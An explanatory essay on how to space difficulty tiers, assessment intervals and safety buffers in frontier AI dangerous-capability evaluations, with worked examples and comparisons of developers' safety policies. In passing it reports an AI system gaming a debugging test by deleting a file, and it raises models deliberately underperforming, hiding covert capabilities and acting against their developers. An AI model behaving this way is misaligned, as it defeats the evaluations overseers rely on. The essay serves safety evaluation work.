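# How far apart to space difficulty tiers in dangerous capability assessments

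## What a difficulty ladder is and how a level gets skipped

Dangerous capability assessments are tests that help show whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, or cause it on its own. Developers of the most advanced models test for a few such abilities, including breaking into computer systems, helping to make biological or chemical weapons, and automating AI research. A difficulty ladder groups the tasks used to test one of these abilities into tiers, from easy to hard. A model passes a tier when it succeeds on a stated share of that tier's tasks. The lower tiers serve as an early warning. When a model starts to pass them, its developer has reason to think that the dangerous ability is getting closer.

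The results feed into frontier safety policies, the protocols in which AI companies commit to keeping their models' risks at an acceptable level. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve developers with such a policy and dated the first to September 2023. Many of these policies depend on a capability threshold, the level of capability at which serious harm becomes possible without new safeguards.

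### Why evaluators test below the threshold

Testing only for the dangerous ability would reveal it too late, because safeguards take time to build. As of November 2026, the developer Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Holding back a release does not remove every danger, because thieves can steal a finished model, and a model that pursues its own goals could do damage while only the developer's staff are using it.

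Evaluators therefore look for precursors, smaller abilities that a model should need before it can have the dangerous one. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, arrange them on a gradient from early warnings up to a red line. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, defines a precursor more strictly as a "but for" skill, without which the harmful action is impossible. The main objection, which Pistillo also sets out, is that capabilities emerge too fast, and researchers understand them too poorly, for anyone to draw up an accurate list. The reply is that experts can start from the parts they agree on. That is a reasonable start, but the lower tiers of any ladder still depend partly on a guess about which abilities come first.

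*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reconstructs the procedure that developers' safety plans appear to follow. Evaluators work out how future models could cause harm, decide which precursors would show up earlier, design tasks that stand in for those precursors, and try to get the current model to do the tasks. If it can, the developer stops development or deployment until sufficient precautions are in place. This procedure assumes that the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability, in time and in computing power, is wide enough for somebody to notice the precursor before the dangerous ability arrives.

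### From a threat model to a set of tasks

The tasks come from a threat model, a concrete account of who could do what harm and how. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an authority deciding whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The authority worries about attacks on critical infrastructure by software developers with no background in cybersecurity. It narrows this worry to insiders, people the infrastructure operators already employ.

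That choice determines which abilities are worth testing. An insider can already program and knows something of the network, so help with ordinary code or with scouting the target from outside adds little. The bottleneck is lateral movement, which means getting from one machine on a network to more important ones while keeping the ability to run malicious code. In the example, the threshold is code that moves through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts. Evaluators can test this against the security products that the operators use.

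Evaluators use stand-in tasks because they don't want to run real attacks, but a stand-in can mislead in both directions. Gekker and colleagues describe an AI system given a debugging task whose score depended on matching the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, submitted an empty string and earned a nearly perfect score. A pass like that shows very little about the ability being tested. A failure also shows little if the model could cause the same harm without the tested skill, which is why Barnett and Thiergart insist that success at the stand-in must be a necessary condition for success at the dangerous task.

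Gekker and colleagues recommend setting tasks at the critical level and within some margin of it, because tasks below that level measure progress towards it. These tasks form a ladder when sorted by difficulty.

### Why the tests run at intervals

An assessment shows where a model stands on the ladder on one date. Doing it well takes expert labour, most of it spent on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Models also change in steps, as one round of training ends and another begins. Developers therefore reserve the full procedure for certain moments and use methods that take less labour in between.

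Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it runs a quicker check after each round of post-training to decide whether another full assessment is due. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Each Risk Report also reviews decisions to use new models internally since the previous report.

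Developers now update their models more often. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. It had built a growing suite of automated tests to keep pace, and it kept slower expert "deep dives" to check that those tests were measuring the right things. Automated testing shortens the assessment interval, the gap between two assessments, only as far as the tests can be trusted to replace expert review.

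### A ladder with a skipped tier

In a hypothetical ladder for the insider threat, each tier has ten tasks, and a model passes a tier by succeeding at five of them. The developer tests one model in March and a newer one in September.

| Tier | Task | Role | March | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter one machine through a weakness named in the task | Intermediate | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | Find the weakness and enter one machine | Intermediate | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
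| 3 | Move from one machine to a second, with no defences running | Trigger: start building stronger safeguards | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 | Cross five machines, with no defences running | Trigger: no release until the safeguards work | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5 | Cross five machines with common security software running | Intermediate | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The capability threshold lies above tier 5 and might be, for example, the ability to cross a replica of a real operator's network undetected and do damage in one attempt out of ten. Tiers 3 and 4 are trigger tiers, because passing them commits the developer to a response. The others are intermediate tiers, which only show how far up the ladder the model has got. The safety buffer is the distance from tier 4, the last trigger, to the threshold. Tier 5 is inside that buffer. Passing it triggers no further response, since every response is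 already due, but it shows how much of the buffer is left.

In March the model is below tier 2, and in September its successor is above tier 4. The developer had planned to build safeguards in the months between tier 3 and tier 4, but now the responses to both tiers are due on the same day and it hasn't started building. Tiers 2 and 3 were skipped, since no assessment found either to be the highest tier passed. The developer loses some information about the pace of progress because tier 2 was skipped, and it loses the time it had planned to use for building safeguards because tier 3 was skipped.

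The buffer was still wide enough, because the September model fails tier 5. A jump is the total rise in capability between two successive assessments, from all causes. A somewhat larger jump would have carried the model over the threshold too, so the buffer has to be wider than the largest jump expected in one interval.

Real policies contain the same parts under other names. Google DeepMind (2024) promised from the start to run its "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. In the 2026 framework, Google sets trigger tiers, called "alert thresholds", marginally below each critical level, specifically in case a model reaches that level before the next assessment cycle. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model still looks far from that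 level, the plan may just be to move the alert threshold. The framework also has lower "tracked" levels, for significant but not severe harm. These are also trigger tiers because Google attaches mitigations to them, although they look like intermediate tiers.

OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, are triggers by design, according to an April 2025 forum analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical at that date. On 5 March 2026, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described OpenAI's first general-purpose model with mitigations for High capability in cybersecurity. Five months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on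 a few days of internal test results and expert assessments. No trigger tier was skipped, since High came first and "cannot rule out" is weaker than a pass. But five months is about the length of one gap between Anthropic's Risk Reports, so a developer that assessed cyber capability only on that schedule could have met both levels at once.

### Three ways the warning can turn out

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, distinguish three cases. In the intended case, evaluators detect the precursors early enough for the developer to put safeguards in place before the dangerous ability emerges. On the invented ladder, this would mean that a June assessment found the model at tier 3.

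In the second case, the precursors come first, but the gap between them and the dangerous ability is smaller than expected, so the ability emerges before the next scheduled assessment. Barnett and Thiergart describe this as a failure to evaluate often enough. Better algorithms or enhancements added after training can close the gap without any increase in training compute, so a developer who schedules tests by compute alone may not notice.

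In the third case, there is no warning period because the dangerous ability arrives together with its precursors or without them. This could happen if a single factor produces both. For instance, a training method that taught a model to keep track of a long plan might improve the skills of tier 3 and the skills at the threshold at the same time. Barnett and Thiergart add that a better way of eliciting a model's abilities could have the same effect. They cite no dangerous ability that has arrived ahead of its precursors, but they argue that nobody has a method for ruling out the possibility.

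Spacing can fix the second case. The developer can move the last trigger tier down, which widens the buffer, or assess more often. Extra tiers between 3 and 4 would not have helped by themselves, because the September model would have passed them in the same six months. In the third case, the tiers give no warning, however low or closely spaced they are, because the model does not pass them before it becomes dangerous. Protection has to come from elsewhere, such as strong security around the model from the start. A developer with only the March and September results cannot distinguish the two cases, because the precursors and the dangerous ability appear in the same interval whether they arrived three months apart or together.

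The danger of discovering a capability late depends on the threat model. If the concern is misuse by outsiders, a thorough assessment before release still lets the developer withhold the model, as long as nobody steals it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing after training may be too late if the concern is that the model will act against its developer, since training and internal use could already lead to a loss of control.

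### Skipped, saturated and missed

Two other failures are easy to confuse with a skipped tier, and they need different repairs.

A ladder is saturated when the model passes nearly all its tasks and the ladder has no harder tier. If the September model had scored nine out of ten on tier 5, the developer would know only that it was somewhere above tier 5. It could be just short of the threshold or far beyond it. When a tier is skipped, the developer still knows where the model stands now and has lost only the record of how it got there. A saturated ladder needs harder tasks, and testing more often with the old ones will not help. Because models quickly surpass many benchmarks, Gekker and colleagues advise designers to estimate in advance how long a suite will stay useful.

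A missed capability is one that the model already has but the test fails to bring out. The clearest example in Barnett and Thiergart is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, it at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and repeated attempts, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. On a ladder, a result like the first would have put the model several tiers too low.

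This is also why a failed tier is weaker evidence than a passed one. A pass proves that the model can do at least that much, while a failure may mean only that the evaluators made too little effort or that the model deliberately underperformed. If a competent attacker could have built the better scaffold at the time of the first assessment, the evaluators missed the capability. If the technique did not exist until later, the model's usable capability jumped between assessments, and the developer has to allow for that as it would for a new model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists both dangers as separate limitations of its case on misalignment: relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

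## How tier spacing, assessment interval and safety buffer fit together

A safety buffer has to cover how much a model's capabilities can grow before its developer notices that it has reached the last trigger tier and responds. This includes growth between two assessments and growth while the developer analyses the results and builds safeguards. The buffer also has to cover measurement error. To add these up, a designer has to express them all on the same scale.

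The first frontier safety policies used effective compute, the training compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Suppose a new model is trained with the same compute as the last one, but better algorithms make it perform as well as the old methods would have with four times as much. Its effective compute is then four times the old model's.

Growth on this scale multiplies, so a rise of 4x followed by a rise of 2x makes 8x. A logarithmic scale turns the multiplication into addition, so the same growth is two doublings plus one, or three. Measured in doublings, 4x is 2, 6x is about 2.6, and 1.5x is about 0.6. Adding doublings this way makes sense only if one doubling is about as big a step at the bottom of the ladder as at the top, which evaluators have to check for each ladder.

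### The spacing rule

B is the buffer, J is the largest jump in one interval, R is the growth during the response, and E is the largest amount by which a test can underestimate a model.

In the worst case, a model is already above the last trigger tier at one assessment, but the test underestimates it and it narrowly fails. Its true position can be almost E above the tier. By the next assessment it has risen by J. This time it passes, because it is now above the tier even after an underestimate of E. The developer starts to respond, and capability rises by another R before the safeguards work. The model is now almost E + J + R above the tier, so the capability threshold must be at least that far away:

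B ≥ J + R + E

E appears only once in the sum, although there are two assessments, because the same limit on the error applies to both. The sum leaves out overestimates because they make the developer respond too early, which wastes money and time but is not dangerous. E should also include uncertainty about where the threshold lies.

R depends on what the developer does after the trigger. If it keeps training and deploying stronger models, R includes all the capability gained while it builds the safeguards. If it stops, R includes only the growth before the stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, included a strict rule for stopping. Once a model needed stronger security that was not yet in place, the company would train no other model of comparable or greater capability, which it defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute". This rule prevents growth from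 further training, but someone who stole the existing model could still improve it with better tools.

### Why trigger tiers have to stand far apart

The same derivation applies to two trigger tiers. The developer wants to finish its response to the lower tier before a model can reach the higher one, so the gap between the tiers must also be at least J + R + E.

Adding triggers close together makes them easier to skip, although it looks like the cautious choice. If trigger tiers are three doublings apart, a jump of two doublings can cross at most one of them. If they are 1.5 doublings apart, the same jump crosses two of them a third of the time, assuming the jump is equally likely to start anywhere between two tiers. If they are one doubling apart, it crosses two every time, and both responses are due at once.

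The rule can require a wide buffer, as the invented insider-threat ladder shows. Suppose its five tiers are at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 doublings and the threshold is at 8. The March model is at 0.5 and the September model at 4.5, a jump of 4 doublings in six months. Let E be half a doubling and R one doubling, which at this pace allows six weeks to respond. The rule then requires a buffer of 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5 doublings, but the buffer above tier 4, the last trigger, is only 4 doublings wide. It was wide enough this time because the March model happened to start so low. A model just below tier 4 in March would have been at the threshold by September.

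To satisfy the rule with assessments every six months, the developer would have to move its last trigger down to 2.5 and the earlier one to −3, well below tier 1. The March model would already have passed the trigger at −3, so the developer should have started building safeguards before the first assessment in the example.

The developer could instead assess every three months. If growth is steady, J falls to 2 doublings and the required distance to 3.5, which puts the two triggers at 4.5 and 1. The model is below both in March. It reaches 2.5 in June, so the developer starts building safeguards. By the time it reaches the release trigger at 4.5 in September, the developer has had three months to build them, twice the time it needed.

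More frequent tests help less if the growth comes all at once. If the September model finishes training in August, a June assessment of released models covers only the March model, so J is still 4. To reduce J, the developer would have to test the new model during training. But an unfinished model has not been through all its fine-tuning, and its results may not rise steadily with compute, so E is larger. A shorter interval can therefore reduce J while increasing E.

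Intermediate tiers are exempt from the rule, because skipping one loses only information. They can be half a doubling apart if the evaluators have the resources for the tasks. A designer who wants a finer view of progress should add intermediate tiers and leave the triggers where they are.

### Anthropic's buffer of 6x

Anthropic (2023) set numbers for the assessment interval and safety buffer in the first version of its policy. It used a set of warning-sign tests as the trigger for "AI Safety Level 3", the level at which its models would need much stronger security and protection against misuse. The company committed to running the tests after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for tests that would trigger 6x below the level of real concern.

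Anthropic chose a buffer larger than the interval so that training could safely continue during testing. If a model passed the tests and the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training while it built them, so R had to cover only the testing.

After the planned 4x growth between tests, a 6x buffer has only a factor of 1.5 left, or about 0.6 of a doubling. This is too little for even one moderate surprise. Suppose a model is just short of the trigger at one test and somebody then finds a new scaffold worth a further 2x. By the next test the model has gained 8x (3 doublings), which exceeds the 6x buffer (2.6 doublings) and overshoots the threshold by a third.

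With an interval of 2x, the same buffer would leave a margin of 3x. The 2x surprise would bring the total to only 4x, still inside the buffer. Anthropic mentioned this shorter interval as an option for higher safety levels, where the risks would be greater, and also mentioned a more conservative buffer.

The factor of 1.5 had to cover foreseeable gains too. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from October 2024, quotes growth estimates that the company published that month. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* gives them as 4.2x a year from more computing power, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from improvements after training, the last an informal guess. Together they make about 35x a year, an average for 2018 to 2024. Applied to the 2023 scheme, with one month for the tests, they give this budget:

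| Use of the buffer | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Planned growth between tests | 4.0x | 2.0 |
| Three months of post-training gains, at 3x a year | 1.3x | 0.4 |
| One month of growth during testing, at 35x a year | 1.3x | 0.4 |
| Total, before any measurement error | 7.1x | 2.8 |
| Buffer | 6.0x | 2.6 |

The total exceeds the budget even if nothing unexpected happens. This is a worst case, since a model would rarely reach the full 4x and the full three months at once. The post also suggests that 3x a year for post-training may be too high, but at 2x the total is still about 6.2x.

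This leaves nothing for E, which could be large. The 2023 policy defined one dangerous level as success on half of a set of autonomous tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. In a later test report, Anthropic treated five such tasks as its internal "yellow line", the score beyond which it could no longer rule out the dangerous level. A commenter under the post objected that tasks as hard as those that define the threshold are not clearly below it. The sampling error with five tasks is also very large, since a model with a true success rate of 50% has an even chance of passing two or fewer. The commenter suggested as a possible defence that Anthropic may have counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. That would make the test easier and recover some buffer, but nobody had worked out how much.

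Anthropic also treated a buffer of more than 6x as a fault. If a model triggered the tests and closer analysis showed that it was far below the dangerous level, the company would write new tests before continuing training. A trigger that comes too early can halt work for no benefit, and after several false alarms a developer may take the next alarm less seriously.

### Why Anthropic lengthened its interval

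In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, and the review is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The most recent tests at that point had finished three days after the three-month limit because the teams were improving their elicitation. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the evaluators had not designed their tests to establish the 6x buffer. They had no method for predicting a buffer with confidence, so they relied on observation and rough estimates. The company judged the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

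In the October 2024 version, Anthropic kept the 4x trigger and doubled the calendar interval to six months. It explained that testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. It also replaced the 6x figure with a general requirement to estimate how further training and research would change the results, because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how wide a buffer should be.

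The spacing rule lets us check this reasoning. At 3x a year, post-training improvements add about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six, so the longer interval increases J by about 0.4 of a doubling. It is worthwhile if the extra time reduces E by at least that much. This is plausible, because a rushed assessment that overlooks a scaffold as good as Project Naptime's can be wrong by much more than that. But the argument works only if the teams spend the extra months on elicitation. Near a threshold, the longer interval also leaves a dangerous model undetected for longer.

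*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepted a six-month assessment interval for the time being. It warned that later, when models would be closer to dangerous and progress faster, a developer could release a new model on the grounds that it had tested an earlier one within six months and found it outside the buffer. Testing the final model before release would be safer, although it delays the release and pressures the evaluators to hurry.

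The wording also had a gap, because Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed but didn't define the word. The author pointed out that a company that checked at five and a half months, and next at seven and a half, could exceed the limit without breaking the rule. An Anthropic employee replied that the company meant a full assessment at least every six months. Another commenter thought the purpose was to set when tests start, not when they finish, since nobody knows in advance how long they will take. The difference matters when judging a ladder, because the time from start to finish belongs in R. In version 2.2, Anthropic said a full assessment and the decision based on it should ideally take about a month.

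Version 2.2 also shows why the policy used both effective compute and elapsed time to decide when to test. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by measuring it on data relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It had no measure for what fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds added later, so it set a limit in months for those. A model could nearly reach both limits before a test was required.

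### The intervals other developers set

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with compute multiples, and they chose very different ones. Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI set their own intervals and margins.

| Framework | When a new assessment is due | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After 4x effective compute, and every 3 months | 6x |
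| OpenAI, December 2023 | After more than 2x effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | No multiple |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | After 6x effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) | Promised, with no multiple |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After 4x effective compute, or 6 months of post-training improvements | No multiple |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before the release of a new frontier model, or after a substantial advance | No multiple |
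| EU code of practice, July 2025 | At trigger points the developer chooses | A safety margin the developer chooses |
| Google, 2026 | Before the first external release, with a quicker check after each round of post-training | Alert thresholds "marginally" below each critical level |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models | Argued case by case |

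The early assessment intervals were 1 doubling at OpenAI, 2 at Anthropic and about 2.6 (6x) at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's interval was as wide as Anthropic's buffer, so a developer that used both would have had no margin left for analysis, measurement error or a new scaffold. Google DeepMind promised an adequate buffer but gave no number, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it was wider than 6x.

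OpenAI's 2x interval looks the most cautious and would have left the most room inside any given buffer, but it was also the most demanding. Computing power contributes 4.2x growth a year and algorithms contribute 2.8x, so effective compute doubles about every three and a half months, and a single large training run can pass through several doublings.

Both companies have since dropped the multiples. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI assesses new frontier models before release. It also assesses agents that substantially advance the frontier, including significant ones that only its own staff use. Google ties its full assessments to first external releases. Assessing at these events ensures that somebody tests the model people will use, but it makes the size of the jump between assessments depend on the release schedule. A company that saves three small upgrades for a single launch, for example,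 faces a jump equal to all three.

The EU code lets developers choose the numbers but is fairly specific about what they must take into account. They define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They then add a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, and safeguards that work less well than expected. The first two correspond closely to J and E. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can set by time, training compute, stage of development or type of access. They also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. An auditor could therefore ask a signatory for its value of each term, but the signatory could meet the code with a much narrower margin than Anthropic's 6x.

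### Reports every three to six months

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0. It explained that nobody could yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had passed a risk threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. For future models, it replaced its fixed safety levels with case-by-case arguments that the risk is low. Regular Risk Reports replaced the 4x trigger.

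Anthropic also made a change outside the assessment schedule that affects tier spacing. It dropped its commitment to pause when safeguards were not ready, as Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. The pause had kept R small in the 2023 scheme. Without it, R has to cover building the safeguards as well as testing. At 35x a year, six months of building allows 5.9x growth, almost the whole of the old buffer. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and an escape clause let it relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, so R may always have been larger in practice than on paper. The halt to general releases that Eadicicco reported in November 2026 reduces R again for misuse by outsiders, but it does not stop growth in the models Anthropic uses internally.

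Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has the same reporting interval. Anthropic added a coverage date, up to 30 days before publication, and each report need only be complete up to that date. This gives staff time to write a careful report, but the coverage dates of two successive reports can be seven months apart if the first is 30 days before publication and the second is the day of publication. The separate analyses of individual models should shorten the gap in the cases that matter most, but they depend on Anthropic judging that a model is "significantly more capable", which it used to decide with a fixed multiple.

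A fixed interval in months also covers more of the capability scale as progress speeds up. At 35x a year, growth is 2.4x in three months and 5.9x in six. If the pace doubles, so that one year brings two years' progress, growth is 5.9x in three months and 35x in six. At the six-month upper limit, J therefore rises from 2.6 doublings to 5.1 with no change in the reporting schedule.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met when AI doubles the rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared in a share prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold, "though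 this assessment is uncertain".

A developer that acts on a forecast starts its response before the jump arrives, so it needs less room between the trigger and the threshold. It still needs enough to cover the error in the forecast. In this case, the forecast came when the measurements were already unclear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

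The same capability shows how quickly models can move from one threshold to the next. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower one was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration of progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, it dropped the lower threshold and kept a version of the higher one, which it declared met in November. Nine months therefore passed between serious doubt about the lower threshold and the declaration on the higher one, or between one and a half and three reporting intervals. The distance between the thresholds is only approximate, because Anthropic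 reworded the definition twice during that time.

### Fixed multiples or judgement

The best argument for a fixed multiple is that outsiders can check it. Simple division shows the weakness of a 6x buffer with a 4x interval, and critics could find the loophole in "routinely" because the rest of the sentence contained numbers. Nobody can run the same check on a buffer described as adequate, or on an alert threshold set marginally below a critical level. A multiple also binds a company when it has the most reason to delay a test, with a finished model waiting for release. A compute multiple requires more tests when progress accelerates, because it follows capability instead of the calendar.

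However, nobody can measure effective compute directly. Developers infer it from noisy test results, and Anthropic described its own method as an open research question. The usual versions also leave out most improvements made after training, which are the source of many surprises. Setting the buffer is harder still. To place a trigger 6x below a threshold, evaluators must predict how a model with six times the effective compute would do on tasks that no model can yet perform. Anthropic tried for a year and could not do this with confidence, so a precise number may reassure people more than it should.

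Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, since each declaration could bring very costly safeguards or a pause. An evaluator who knows that a pass will halt the company may score an ambiguous result as a failure. This underestimates the model's capability, which increases E in the spacing rule. But executives weighing a case-by-case argument face the same pressure, and it can influence their judgment more.

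The objections about measurement are correct, but they don't justify removing the numbers. J, R and E have some size even if nobody writes them down, and a developer that is less sure of them needs a wider buffer. Anthropic dropped the 6x figure because it could not predict the right one, but that uncertainty showed that E was large, which was a reason to keep a minimum and raise it.

A sensible compromise is to reassess after a fixed multiple or a fixed number of months, whichever comes first, and to let judgement shorten the interval but never lengthen it. Version 2.2 came close to this. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a full assessment at any time. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were in place.

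### Limiting the jump

With that last power, the developer can work out how large a jump the remaining distance allows, rather than how wide the buffer must be for a given jump. If D is the distance from the model's measured position to the threshold, the next jump can be at most D − R − E.

Suppose R and E are half a doubling each. A model measured at 3 doublings below the threshold may grow by 2 doublings, or 4x, before the next assessment. At 1.5 doublings below, it may grow by only half a doubling, or about 1.4x. The interval between assessments therefore shrinks as models approach the threshold, which spares the developer frequent testing while they are far below it. The method controls only the growth a developer plans, so a designer still has to subtract an allowance for new tools.

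Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* extends the idea to a whole company by proposing that a developer work out how fast it could safely advance with its current procedures and commit not to go faster. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes something similar as law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation to pace the frontier of AI and set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He also calls for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Evaluators who are always present could notice a jump within days, without waiting for the next report.

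A speed limit would cap J directly, so the other parts of the ladder could stay where they are. But in Forethought's version, the commitment lapses if keeping it would make the developer fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. A developer that relies on such a limit should size its buffer for the jump it would make without the limit.

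## Choosing the scale on which difficulty is measured

All the terms in the spacing rule must use the same unit. A tier is a set of tasks and a jump is a change in models, so the scale has to measure both tasks and models, in steps of roughly equal size. None of the scales in use does all of this well.

### Effective compute

Doublings of effective compute measure what went into a model rather than how hard a task is, so evaluators can place a tier on this scale only after seeing which models pass it. If a model at 4x fails a tier and the next model, at 16x, passes it, the tier lies somewhere within those two doublings. A tier that no model has passed cannot be placed on the scale, and the capability threshold is normally above such a tier.

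Doubling effective compute also improves some skills more than others. A model trained more on code may improve a lot at hacking and very little at biology. Effective compute is therefore a poor unit for spacing the tiers, but it is a good one for deciding when to test, because a developer can estimate it before a training run starts.

### Human completion time

The best-developed alternative grades a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method. METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who mostly worked with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from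 four file names, took seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 100% success on very short tasks to 0% on very long ones:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

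Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon at any other success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1, the curve predicts 80% success on half-hour tasks, 67% at one hour, 50% at two, 33% at four and 20% at eight. With this slope, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

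The pass mark is therefore part of the scale. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Raising the pass mark from 50% to 80% moves a tier up by about two doublings, even if the tasks stay the same.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The measurement also depends on which people are timed. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. That is a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, so a "one-hour tier" means little unless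 the designer specifies who would take an hour to do the tasks.

Even with the right people, the times are noisy. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest tasks depend mostly on guesses. In January, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

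An error that affects all tasks equally does little harm to spacing, because it moves the tiers and the models together. It becomes serious if the threshold comes from outside the task set, for example from a threat model based on "a month of expert work". An error that changes with task length is worse, because it distorts the distances between tiers. For example, ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger people took the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and compress the top of the scale. The public data are not enough to determine whether this happened.

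### How much depends on the curve

Nothing about how models work requires a logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calls it a convenient functional form and compares it with an exponential decay in human time on a set of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models nearly identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. A ranking is enough to tell which model is ahead, but deciding how far apart to space tiers requires distances on the difficulty scale.

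In its March analysis, METR tested how much the horizons depend on the curve's shape by fitting curves with thicker tails, a common slope for all models, or no fixed shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The estimates differ because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve assigns these failures an extremely low probability, so it becomes shallower to fit them, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

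An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows the distortion. METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better performance, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

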